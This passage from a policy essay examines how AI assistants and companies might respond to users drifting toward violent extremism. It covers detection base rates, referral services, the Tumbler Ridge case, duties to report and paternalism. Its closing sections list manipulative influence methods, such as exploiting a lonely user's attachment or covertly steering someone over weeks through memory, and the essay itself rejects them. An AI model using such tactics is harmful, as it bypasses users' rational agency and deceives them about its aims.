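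Nobody knows for certain what caused the harm. A later analysis by McCord and two other researchers traced much of it to boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, where they may have encouraged each other to misbehave. Software doesn't send B to camp with other troubled teenagers, but it might recommend an online group where something similar could happen. McCord had also suggested that the boys came to depend on outside help, or that the program raised hopes that ordinary life didn't meet. Both could happen to a teenager who talks to a patient assistant every evening.

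Most youth mentoring seems to help a little, so this result is an exception. It matters because most participants were grateful, and researchers could see the problem only because they had a comparison group. An AI company that offered a sustained intervention would need one too, and would have to measure bad outcomes as well as the ones it hoped for.

### Losing trust in help

Even people who don't feel accused may decide that help is unsafe if the people behind it hide their identity. Say No to Terror, an Arabic-language campaign in the Middle East, did not reveal its sponsor. According to Treacy and colleagues, 60 percent of the comments on its YouTube videos were negative, many of them from people who distrusted the sponsor or thought the campaign confused Islam with terrorism. People made 359 parodies, which drew nearly 400,000 views. The campaign's Facebook page got 954,000 likes and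 no negative comments, so the reaction depended heavily on the audience. Still, viewers expressed anger or mistrust toward sponsors or channels in five of the evaluations in the review.

For C, the consequences could be more serious than a parody. C might tell an assistant about the group, read later that the company passes some conversations to the police, and conclude that exit programs do the same. EXIT-Germany, which shares nothing with the authorities without permission, would then lose a client. Nobody appears to have measured how often distrust spreads from one service to another. But visitors to the New Zealand counseling website paid most attention to its answers about confidentiality, so people in C's position evidently care about it.

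As a precaution, an assistant should be truthful about what happens to a conversation. It shouldn't promise confidentiality that its company doesn't guarantee, even if the promise would keep C talking. It can explain that it isn't a confidential service and name one that is. Some users will then stop writing, but they would have had more reason to feel betrayed if they had found out later.

### Moving to a system that agrees

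The main argument against refusing to talk to extremists is that they will talk to someone else. If ChatGPT or Claude turns an extremist user away, the user can switch to Gab's chatbot Arya, which supports extremist ideas in most of its replies. The user then loses the disagreement that ChatGPT or Claude would have offered, and no one else benefits.

There is no direct evidence of how often this happens, because no published study seems to have followed users after an assistant refused to talk to them. The closest research concerns bans on social networks. Shiza Ali and colleagues found in 2021 that people whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended became more active and more toxic on Gab, which later built Arya, although their potential audience shrank. Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi of Meta found that after Facebook removed members of six banned hate organizations, the organizations' followers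 saw and produced less hateful content on average. Those closest to the organizations showed some backlash at first, but it faded.

The results of these studies on bans are mixed, and the case for refusing to talk is weaker than the case for banning. Removing an account protects other people from what its owner posts, which may outweigh the harm of making the owner angrier. A private conversation with an assistant has no audience to protect, so a refusal that drives the user to Arya does harm without that benefit. However, a refusal is much milder than a ban, since B can still use the assistant for homework, and many users will just change the subject.

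Goldfien and Woolslayer advised the State Department to use takedowns sparingly and combine them with other measures. An assistant can likewise refuse practical help and keep talking. The risk that D will move to another system is no reason to give D practical information, because that system might not supply it, and finding one that does takes time.

Counter-extremist videos can also lead users to extremist material. A study of YouTube in the review by Treacy and colleagues found that someone watching counter-extremist videos could be two clicks away from extremist ones, because both used similar keywords. The study used a blank user profile, so a real viewer's recommendations might differ. Even so, rather than show B a video about the replacement theory, an assistant would do better to summarize the video or link to a page without recommendations.

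### Two replies to User B

Suppose B writes that nobody at school talks to them and that migrants are replacing people like them. One possible reply is a lecture:

"The Great Replacement is a white supremacist conspiracy theory that has inspired mass shootings. Repeating it is harmful and could have serious consequences for you. Please reflect on your biases."

Another takes the loneliness seriously and disputes the claim:

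"Having nobody to talk to at school sounds miserable. I don't think anyone is replacing you, though. People migrate for work, family or safety, and there's no evidence of a plan behind it. Some of the new kids may not have anyone to talk to either. What made you think it was planned?"

The first two claims in the lecture are true. Both replies reject the theory, but they differ in what else they do. Schirch and colleagues' review of 25 ways to answer hateful posts covers most of the relevant research.

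| Feature | Which reply has it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label for the belief | Lecture | Lowered belief a little in the trial on antisemitic theories, much less than arguments did |
| Warning of consequences | Lecture | No significant effect on people who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets; fewest responses (15%) in ISD's 2015 pilot |
| Acknowledging a grievance | Second reply | Associated with constructive exchanges in a study of 15,000 comments |
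| Empathy for the people targeted | Second reply | The only one of three approaches that consistently reduced hateful tweets |
| Facts | Both, though only the second explains | Usually helpful, but can increase hostility if the tone is antagonistic |
| A question | Second reply | Little tested; 36% responded in the pilot |

The tweets come from an experiment with 1,350 users, which is unusually good evidence because it measured what people did. Users who received a message expressing empathy for the people they had attacked deleted more hateful tweets and posted fewer over the next four weeks. Humor had no significant effect. The pilot is much weaker evidence because it was very small and counted even hostile reactions as responses. Offers of help had the highest response rate, at 92 percent.

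Mockery would make the lecture worse. In one study that Schirch and colleagues cite, humor that humiliated people who posted hate made them more resistant to change. In another, sarcastic replies from journalists damaged the news outlet's credibility and made readers less willing to join the discussion. In some research on Twitter, however, sarcasm reduced extreme speech over time, though it sometimes increased hate in the short term. An assistant has little reason to take that risk with a lonely teenager.

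The second reply is probably better, but nobody has tested the two against each other on people like B. Schirch and colleagues found little evidence for any of the 25 approaches. The label in the lecture probably won't strengthen B's belief, since experiments have rarely found a backfire effect. B is more likely to close the window, which would end any chance to explain why the theory is false.

A developer who takes these risks seriously could easily make the opposite mistake and train the assistant to put keeping B in the conversation above everything else. A reply that calls B's fear of being replaced understandable avoids pressure, stigma and displacement, but it also confirms the theory that B is being replaced, and a sycophantic assistant may go on to reinforce that belief. Schirch and colleagues could find no research on the common advice to agree with part of what someone has posted.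 An assistant that follows this advice should agree that B is lonely but still dispute the claim that B is being replaced, even if B leaves.

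## Identifying users at risk, referring them and reporting them

An assistant can dispute User B's claim about migrants without knowing anything about B, because the claim is false whoever makes it. But the company has to judge what sort of person is typing, usually from text alone, before it offers B help or reports User D to the police.

### What an assistant can see

An assistant has access to the messages in one account and, if memory is on, some notes from earlier chats. The company may also know the user's rough location and estimated age. None of this shows whether what the user writes is true. A villain's lines in a novel, a teenager's joke and a real plan can read the same. People may also share an account or have several.

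Human assessors have far more information than a chatbot does. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the ERG22+, a guide that lists 22 factors in three groups: how engaged someone is with an extremist cause, whether they intend harm, and whether they are capable of it. Assessors can interview the person, read the case file and speak to colleagues who know them. Exit Sweden's staff take about three months over an assessment. A chat may reveal engagement and sometimes intent, but it is poor evidence of capability, since a user can falsely claim to have a gun or fail to mention one.

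An assistant has one advantage in identifying users at risk. Elliot Taylor, the founder of ThroughLine, said in The Star that people in distress tend to share things online that they are too embarrassed to tell a person. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that 64 percent had told family or friends about their intention to act. Some future attackers will presumably tell an assistant. But a study of attackers can't show how many other people say similar things and never hurt anyone.

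Even professionals who meet people face to face often misjudge who is at risk. Britain's Prevent program receives several thousand referrals a year, and its Channel program takes on only a small share of them. Some of the others get help elsewhere, so not all of those referrals were mistakes, but many of the people referred needed no counter-extremism support. Prevent also closed three referrals about the teenager who went on to murder three girls in Southport in 2024.

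### Detecting people instead of posts

Software can classify a post fairly well because the evidence, such as praise for a massacre, is in the text. To classify a person, it has to infer what they believe or will do, and researchers seldom find out whether the inference was right.

A 2018 study of Twitter shows how good results can mislead. Miriam Fernandez, Moizzah Asif and Harith Alani reported a score of up to 0.9 out of 1 for detecting users with pro-ISIS views. The score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of supporters the software detects. But they tested the software on 112 pro-ISIS users and 112 ordinary ones. Suppose it detects 90 percent of supporters and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. In a population with one supporter per 10,000 people, only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

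Current models read text much better than the software of 2018, but no one appears to have published a test of how accurately any system can tell, from chats with an assistant, who will join a violent group or carry out an attack. In *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Grenada Chronicle, Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez says that today's models cannot "reliably" distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. He suggests that a credible threat may only become visible across several conversations.

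### Ten million wrong flags

Suppose an assistant has one billion users and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100,000 people, is at risk of violent extremism. Suppose also that a detector finds 90 percent of those at risk. The table shows the results if it wrongly flags either 1 percent or 0.01 percent of everyone else.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.01% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 90,000 | 90,000 |
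| At risk and missed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 47% |

A detector that is right about 99 percent of harmless users is therefore wrong in more than 99 percent of its flags. The general formula is:

*share of flags that are right = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* is the share of those users the detector finds, and *f* is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, *f* has to be about as small as *p* before even half of the flags are right. Finding more of the people at risk hardly raises the share of correct flags. If the 1 percent detector found all 100,000 of them, that share would rise only from 0.9 to 1 percent.

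These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many users are at risk, but the real problem is probably harder in at least two ways. One is that every conversation gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. If a harmless user has 500 conversations a year and the detector wrongly flags 0.01 percent of conversations, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a year is about 5 percent. In practice the errors would cluster on people who write thrillers or study terrorism, so fewer users would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

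The other is that the police need to know who is about to attack, and far fewer people are about to attack than are at risk. Suppose 1 user in 10 million, or 100 people in all, is planning an attack. The detector with a 0.01 percent false positive rate would find 90 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 other users, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be right.

Human review helps a lot but doesn't solve this. If reviewers keep 90 percent of the real cases and dismiss 99 percent of the false ones, they will pass on 81 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing every flag for ten minutes would take about ten staff a year, which a large company can afford. But the reviewers read the same words that the software misclassified, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

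### What a wrong flag costs

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the assistant or the company does next. A response is worthwhile if the chance that the flag is right exceeds:

*cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + benefit of a right one)*

If a flag only makes the assistant answer more carefully, User A, the student, might get an extra sentence of context about a terrorist group. If the benefit of answering one person at risk more carefully equals the harm of 200 needless sentences, the flag needs only a 0.5 percent chance of being right. Even the detector that wrongly flags ten million people meets that threshold.

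If a flag sends a police officer to the user's home, and a wrong visit does a third as much harm as a right one does good, the flag needs a 25 percent chance of being right to justify the visit. When the 0.01 percent detector flags someone as planning an attack, its chance of being right is nearly 300 times too low. Even after human review, only about one case in 13 is real, which is still below 25 percent.

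| Response to a flag | What it does to a harmless user | How reliable the flag must be |
|---|---|---|
| Answer more carefully | Slightly longer or more guarded answers | Not very |
| Mention a service once | Puzzles or insults some people | Somewhat, or the user's own words must invite it |
| Try to persuade over many sessions | Steers someone who never needed or wanted it | Very |
| Report to the police | May bring questioning, a police record or armed officers | Extremely, and a person must check it |

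How to weigh the harms is a matter of judgment. A longer answer is otherwise harmless, but it stigmatizes Muslims if the assistant gives it mainly to them. Stopping one attack may save many lives, which justifies accepting more mistaken reports than in ordinary policing. But a report only helps if the police can use it, and a force that receives a dozen false reports for every real one may start reading them less carefully.

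The assistant can avoid much of this problem by responding to what a user says instead of to a guess about the user. If a young user writes about having no one to talk to, the assistant can mention a youth helpline without deciding whether the user is being radicalized. If another user asks how people leave a violent group, it can name an exit program, which is still a useful answer if the user turns out to be a journalist.

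### ThroughLine's referral tool

ThroughLine already runs a referral system for other crises. For example, when an assistant detects signs that a user may be suicidal, it routes the user to ThroughLine, which matches them with an available service nearby. The network has 1,600 human-run helplines in 180 countries.

ThroughLine is discussing a version for violent extremism with the Christchurch Call, which would advise ThroughLine as it builds the tool. Taylor expects the tool to combine a chatbot trained to respond to people who show signs of extremism with referrals to offline mental health services. He said the company is working with experts instead of relying on the general data used to train language models.

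In April 2026, ThroughLine was testing the technology but had no release date, and it doesn't appear to have launched it publicly since. The Christchurch Call's Elevate benchmark, which Jankowicz covered in November, tests chatbots but doesn't refer anyone. Galen Lamphere-Englund, a counterterrorism adviser who represents the Call, also hoped to offer the product to gaming forum moderators and to parents and caregivers. That may be a better place to start, because a worried mother knows much more about her son than a chatbot does.

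ThroughLine hasn't decided whether the tool will alert the authorities to dangerous users. Taylor said the company would consider the risk of making someone's behavior worse. The decision will matter a great deal to C, because a chatbot that may call the police offers a different service from one that doesn't, even if both give the same phone number.

Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the idea but thought its success might depend on how good the follow-up is and on the services users are referred to. The evidence on exit programs supports him. Most of the work happens after the first contact, so the value of a referral is limited by the quality of the service it leads to.

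### Who would answer

ThroughLine built its network in 180 countries for crises such as self-harm and domestic violence. A volunteer on a suicide line may be very good with a lonely teenager like B and have no idea how to get C out of an armed group. Specialized exit programs exist in Germany, Scandinavia, Britain, North America, Australia and some other places. Elsewhere there may be none, or only a state program for prisoners, and contacting the state could put C in danger. An assistant should know which kind of service it is recommending.

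Exit programs are also small, and Exit Sweden helped fewer than 20 clients a year. If the 1 percent detector in the example offered a referral to everyone it flagged, about 10 million people would see it. In Moonshot's Canadian pilot, about one advertisement in 2,000 led to a conversation with a counselor. At that rate, the 10 million offers would lead to about 5,000 conversations. If 1 percent of the users got in touch, that would be 100,000 conversations, or about 63 for each of ThroughLine's 1,600 helplines. General helplines might handle that many over a year, but exit programs could not, and most of the callers wouldn't need an exit program.

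The Irish messaging service spunout has reported that more young people are coming to it from chatbots, and that they arrive in greater distress and take longer to calm down (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). Staff call the emergency services when they can't calm someone. The chatbots may be sending the right people, or may have kept them talking for too long first. Either way, each conversation takes more staff time, so an AI company that sends people to a charity ought to help pay for the extra work.

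### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. Investigators have not established a motive, so this may not have been violent extremism. But OpenAI had faced the same choice with the attacker that it would face with User D.

In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated system flagged conversations between the attacker and ChatGPT that described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), the company banned the account but decided that the conversations did not meet its criteria for telling the police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The province alleges that the safety team recommended contacting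 the police and that the company's leaders overruled the team.

The software and the reviewers had therefore both identified the right person. If the lawsuit is right, the failure came afterward, when the company decided what to do. The ban didn't end the attacker's use of ChatGPT either, because the attacker had a second account, which was discovered after the shooting.

Nobody can know whether a report would have saved the eight lives. Police had already visited the family's home several times over the attacker's mental health, and had seized guns there and later returned them. According to American prosecutors, the attacker discussed the plan from November 2025 with a man in Washington State, who didn't report it and now faces a conspiracy charge. Those messages were on Discord, where OpenAI couldn't see them.

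The history with the police is also the best argument for reporting. The police knew about the guns but had not read the violent scenarios that OpenAI had read, and OpenAI presumably didn't know about the guns. The two pieces of information were much more alarming together, and only the police were in a position to combine them. If a company waits to report until its own evidence is conclusive, it will sometimes withhold information that others need.

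### What changed afterwards

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and were disappointed by the lack of concrete changes, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Justice minister Sean Fraser threatened to legislate if OpenAI didn't change its approach quickly, The Logic reported.

Two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact and said it would get better at detecting people who return after a ban, in a letter described in Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). It had also loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Reviewers used to look for an "imminent and credible risk", but they now consider that a user may be about to become violent without having discussed the target, means and timing in the chat. OpenAI wrote that it would refer the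 June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. It did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed.

OpenAI's leaders later apologized for not notifying the authorities. But in October, the company challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

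The main change in law would be Bill C-34, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), which the government introduced in June. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service. The service would have to suit the situation, be open at the time and let the user talk to a person. This standard is demanding, since Moonshot's Canadian counselors were often off duty when people got in touch.

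The bill's rules for chatbots don't require companies to notify the police. A company would have to disclose its criteria, "if any", for deciding when to notify them, and how often it did so. The government could add measures for emergencies by regulation. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)), and in September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held to account.

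Others think the bill goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a chatbot can't interrupt a conversation about a planned killing unless software checks every conversation for one. This is correct, though OpenAI was already doing such checks in 2025. The law would therefore regulate an existing practice at the largest companies, but it would require a small company that doesn't monitor conversations now to build a surveillance system. The bill had not become law on October 19, when the justice minister tabled a statement on its compatibility with constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved.

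### The case for a narrow duty to report

American law lets companies disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life, although it isn't clear that the requirement covers private chats with an assistant.

The argument for a duty to report is that a company shouldn't be free to ignore a user who names an intended victim and a day. Its leaders have reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of bad publicity and of losing users. Under a rule, companies would also treat users of different assistants alike, and users would know in advance what companies will report.

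Canada's Supreme Court set out a test for a similar problem in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man had told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill women in Vancouver. The court held that public safety can override even a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. It considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent.

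User D meets the first two conditions by naming a target and calling for violence, and would meet the third by mentioning a date or a weapon at hand. Users B and C don't meet any of them. The test excludes nearly all extremist talk, and under it nobody can be reported to the police just for belonging to a group or holding an ugly opinion.

But the test might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI read the conversations eight months before the attack and it is far from clear that the user identified a target in them. A duty narrow enough to protect most users would probably not have applied to the case that made people want such a duty. OpenAI's looser criteria would catch more such cases but also produce more false reports.

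A reasonable compromise is to require the company to report a user when all three conditions hold, and to allow it to report when a trained reviewer finds a serious risk but one condition is missing. In less serious cases, the company could offer the user a referral. Dukić and colleagues similarly recommend referral when harm is not imminent and a clear reporting process for the most serious cases.

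Even a clear case can be a false alarm. In August 2026, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had the executive "in his sights". The man told a newspaper that he had been joking. Police neither detained nor charged him, Grenada Chronicle reports. Anthropic was right to report him, because the alleged threat involved a specific target and weapon. If the report was a mistake, it seems to have done little harm, though a different police force might have forced its way into his home.

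A duty to report could also make companies report too much, because the law would punish them for missing a threat but not for reporting needlessly. The Canadian bill's requirement to count notifications would help only partly. Companies and police should also publish how many reports identified a real threat, because without that figure nobody can tell whether the reporting criteria are too loose.

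Such a duty cannot cover a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer, because no company sees the conversation. A careful attacker could use such a model, but many attackers are not careful. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, went back to the service that had banned them.

### What therapists' duty to warn can teach

Therapists have had a version of this duty for fifty years. In 1969, a student at the University of California told a campus psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. The student stopped coming to therapy, and about two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom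 their patient threatens.

In *Tarasoff*, the case usually cited as the model for a duty to report, the psychologist did report his patient, and the report ended the only relationship in which anyone was trying to reduce the danger. The ruling requires reasonable care, which may mean warning the victim, seeing the patient more often or arranging a hospital stay. An AI company can do little besides talk, refer, ban or report. Its judgments will also be worse, because it doesn't know the person's history and has no therapist who has met him, and it has to make them about hundreds of millions of people instead of one caseload.

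Some evidence also suggests that such duties backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they introduced mandatory duties to warn, and estimated in 2014 that the duties increased homicides by about 5 percent. He suggested that patients may stop disclosing violent thoughts or therapists may avoid dangerous patients. This is only one study, the differences between states may have other causes, and an effect that large is surprising. Still, it means we can't assume that a duty to report saves lives on balance.

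### What C has to fear

The same worry applies to C, who may have committed crimes and is deciding whether to tell anyone about the group. If C thinks an assistant passes conversations to the police, C will probably say nothing. Fear of surveillance can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell abruptly after the revelations about American surveillance in June 2013. Some of the readers who stayed away must have been people like User A.

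Nobody appears to have measured whether reporting policies make people less open with AI assistants. Refusing to talk can do similar harm. Taylor points out that if someone discloses a crisis and the AI shuts down the conversation, "no one knows that happened", and the person may still have no support. Canada's bill would allow a better response, since it would require the chatbot to interrupt and direct the user to help but not to end the conversation.

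A narrow reporting rule does much less than a vague one to discourage C from talking. C wants to leave a group and isn't about to attack anyone, so under the three conditions C's conversation would not be reported to the police. If the rule is "We report imminent threats to life", C can understand it and tell whether it applies to what they want to say. "We may share information about concerning activity" is so vague that a frightened person will assume the worst.

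Even so, an assistant can't offer C confidentiality. A court can order a company to hand over conversations, including C's account of past crimes, whatever the company's own policy is. The honest course is to tell C this early, before C has written anything that could be used as evidence. An assistant might write:

"Before you go into detail, you should know that this chat isn't confidential. The company may contact the police if someone's life is in danger, and a court can order it to hand over what you write. Some exit programs don't share anything without your permission. I can help you find one, and you don't need to tell me what you've done."

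## Paternalism, manipulation and who decides what is extreme

Even if a company could recognize User B correctly and knew how to change B's beliefs without doing harm, it might still be wrong to do so. Voluntary exit programs seldom face this objection because their clients want help leaving, whereas B, the lonely 17-year-old, wanted help with a history essay.

### Whose good is at stake

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. This is the harm principle, and it rules out paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that an act is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

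- It interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy.
- That person has not consented.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will do the person good.

User D calls violence justified and has named a target. The company stops D to protect the target, so it isn't acting paternalistically. Stopping D may also keep D out of prison, but the case for it would be just as strong if D had nothing to lose.

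B has threatened nobody. If an assistant tries to change B's mind because the "Great Replacement" theory will make B bitter and even lonelier, it acts for B's own good and without B's consent. This is paternalism only if it also interferes with B's autonomy. Giving B a reason does not, since B is free to reject it. Mill thought that a man's own good justified "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him", but not compelling him.

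But interfering with someone's autonomy doesn't require force. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information someone has a right to, as interference. He adds that a person who doesn't know what is happening has not consented to it. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that explicitly includes interfering with someone's decision-making. Under either definition, an assistant that hid inconvenient facts from B to keep B from reaching a harmful conclusion would be acting paternalistically.

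Philosophers also disagree about when paternalism is justified. Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge, with no time to warn him. Soft paternalists would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Joel Feinberg, who developed the soft version, thought that when people are not acting fully voluntarily, we may inform them and point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect a voluntary choice they then make. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, likewise describes the soft view as allowing interference only when a choice is not substantially voluntary.

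Suppose a group invites someone to join its hiking club, and that person doesn't know that the members attack migrants. A soft paternalist would tell the person. If the person still wants to join, the harm principle applies, because other people are in danger. If the club only holds legal meetings where people say unpleasant things, a soft paternalist can warn the person but has to leave the decision to them.

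Weak paternalists would interfere only when someone is mistaken about the facts, for example to stop a man who is about to jump from a window because he thinks he will float. Strong paternalists would also interfere when they think someone's values are mistaken. B's belief that somebody is organizing a replacement is a factual mistake. B's wish to live among people with the same customs is a value, and an assistant that tried to remove it would have to rely on strong paternalism, which is much more controversial.

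In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds that Mill makes two kinds of argument against interference. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, which creates only a presumption against it. The other is that free choice has value in itself. The first argument is quite strong against current assistants, which know little about their users' lives, but it would weaken if assistants came to know their users well and judge their interests accurately. The second would still apply, so a more capable assistant would not automatically be more entitled to steer people.

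### How far the protection of others reaches

A company could avoid the charge of paternalism by saying that it changes B's beliefs to protect migrants. This is plausible, because the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 named his manifesto after the theory. But very few people who believe the theory will ever attack anyone.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one believer in 100,000 would carry out an attack and that an intervention halves that risk. An assistant would have to intervene with 200,000 people to prevent one attack, and 199,998 of them would never have attacked anybody. The method matters because those 199,998 people lose nothing if the intervention is an honest paragraph about migration, but if it is weeks of hidden steering, the company has manipulated all of them to stop one attacker.

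The argument from protection also has no obvious stopping point. Believing that an election was stolen, or that abortion is murder, may slightly raise the chance that someone turns violent. A company that intervened against every such belief would end up managing much of politics.

Mill thought the circumstances in which people express an opinion determine whether they may be punished for it. Newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, he wrote, but the state may punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. American law makes a similar distinction. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

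These limits apply to punishment. An assistant that contradicts B isn't punishing anyone, so it can respond much earlier than a court could. But greater interference with a person is justified only when that person is closer to violence. Protecting others can justify calling the police about D, but in B's case it justifies little more than an open argument, which B could hear from anyone.

### Open argument and manipulation

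*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. It allows Anthropic's models to use evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and to appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rule of thumb, it treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset if they found out.

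A better test is whether B could accept the assistant's method if the assistant described it beforehand. The test should be about the method because B might be upset by any contradiction, however honest. B's approval afterwards is not enough, because successful manipulation could also make B glad of the result.

The table applies this test to four ways of influencing B.

| Method | What the assistant would have to tell B | Could B accept it? |
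|---|---|---|
| Saying "I disagree, and here is why" | "I think this is false, and these are my reasons." | Yes, even if B dislikes it |
| Choosing facts with an undisclosed aim | "I picked these examples to make you like migrants more." | Probably not in a history essay |
| Using B's loneliness to gain influence | "I've been warm to you because lonely people are easier to persuade." | No |
| Steering B over weeks through memory | "I've spent a month raising subjects that might change your mind." | Only if B agreed in advance |

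With open disagreement, the reply already contains everything the assistant would have to disclose. B can check the reasons, answer them or ignore them.

Choosing facts is harder to judge, because every answer leaves something out. If B asks why people migrated in the nineteenth century, the assistant has to select a few causes from hundreds. If it selects those most likely to soften B's attitude instead of those that best answer the question, it misleads B about why it chose them, even if each fact is true. Askell and colleagues count selective emphasis among the ways of deceiving someone, and OpenAI lists it among the ways an assistant could improperly steer a user. The assistant could avoid the problem by answering normally and saying separately that it disagrees with the theory. This may persuade B less, since warning people about persuasion halved its effect in one trial, but any effect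 lost this way would have been unfair because it depended on B not knowing that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

Sympathy becomes manipulation when the assistant encourages B's attachment in order to exploit it, perhaps by suggesting that it alone understands B, or by being less warm when B defends the theory. A recruiter for an extremist group might use similar tactics. OpenAI forbids its models to escalate emotional closeness on their own initiative, or to form any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human company. One way to check for manipulation is to ask whether the assistant would be equally kind if B never changed their mind.

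An assistant with memory could steer B in steps too small to notice. It might suggest a novel about refugees one week and a film the next, then bring up B's earlier remark about a friendly new classmate. B could reasonably accept each message but would probably object to the plan connecting them. Using memory to avoid repeating an argument when B returns to the subject is different, because B has chosen to discuss it.

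### What clients of exit programs agree to

Mentors also build trust slowly and hope to use it to influence people. Jeff, the coach at Exit Sweden, would have been manipulating the client he lifted weights with if he had hidden his job. But Exit is open about its aim, so clients agree to it before the work begins, and they can stop coming.

B has agreed to very little. A company could put a sentence about countering extremism in its terms of service, but hardly anyone reads those, and B couldn't reject that sentence without also losing help with homework. An assistant can get more meaningful consent by asking during the conversation:

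"I don't think that's true. Do you want to go through the evidence, or get back to your essay?"

If B says yes, B has agreed to only one discussion. The assistant would have to ask separately for permission to raise the subject again, and B should be able to change that answer later. Even then, B would know less than an exit client does about what to expect, because nobody can yet describe what months of such conversations do to a person.

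User C, the frightened member of a violent group, most needs help and could consent to it much more easily than the other users. If C asks for help leaving, an assistant that helps C plan a first call to an exit program is doing what C wants, so the help isn't paternalistic.

Some programs operate without full consent, such as Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme, which can be compulsory for people convicted of terrorism. A court has convicted those people, and Parliament made the law. An AI company that steered B without asking would have neither B's consent nor any such authority.

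### The objection from legitimacy

Even if an assistant argues openly, somebody has to decide which beliefs it should challenge. Critics can object to a company making that decision because people disagree about what is extreme, governments have called peaceful opponents extreme, one company reaches hundreds of millions of people, and nobody elected it.

Extremism is clearly hard to define. The British government announced a counter-extremism bill in 2015 and again in 2016 but never published one, reportedly because it couldn't find a legally workable definition. In 2016 Maina Kiai, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, warned that it is hard to define a "non-violent extremist" without policing thought and opinion. In 2024 the British government adopted a new definition for its own use. It covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to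 destroy other people's rights or replace liberal democracy. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, objected that the definition focused on ideas more than actions and that people ministers labeled extremist would have no body to appeal to.

Disagreement over what counts as extremist is mostly about borderline cases. Hardly anyone outside ISIS disputes that ISIS is extremist. The disagreement is therefore a strong reason for a company not to try to correct all extreme opinions, but a much weaker reason not to object to massacres.

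Governments have also abused the term "extremist." Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremist in 2017 and the "international LGBT movement" in 2023. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, a 2017 regulation on "de-extremification" treated "abnormal" beards, face veils and refusing to watch state television as signs of extremism. In 2018 the authorities amended it to authorize the centers where they were detaining Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities, and they described this, too, as helping people give up extremist ideas.

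A company that relied on each government's list of extremists would be helping Russia against Jehovah's Witnesses. If it made its own list, it would have to make the political judgments. It could instead require agreement among many independent governments. OpenAI does roughly this in a sample answer about ISIS, which mentions designations by the United States, the United Nations and the European Union. This approach avoids the worst abuses but not every mistake. The United States kept Nelson Mandela on a terrorism watch list until 2008.

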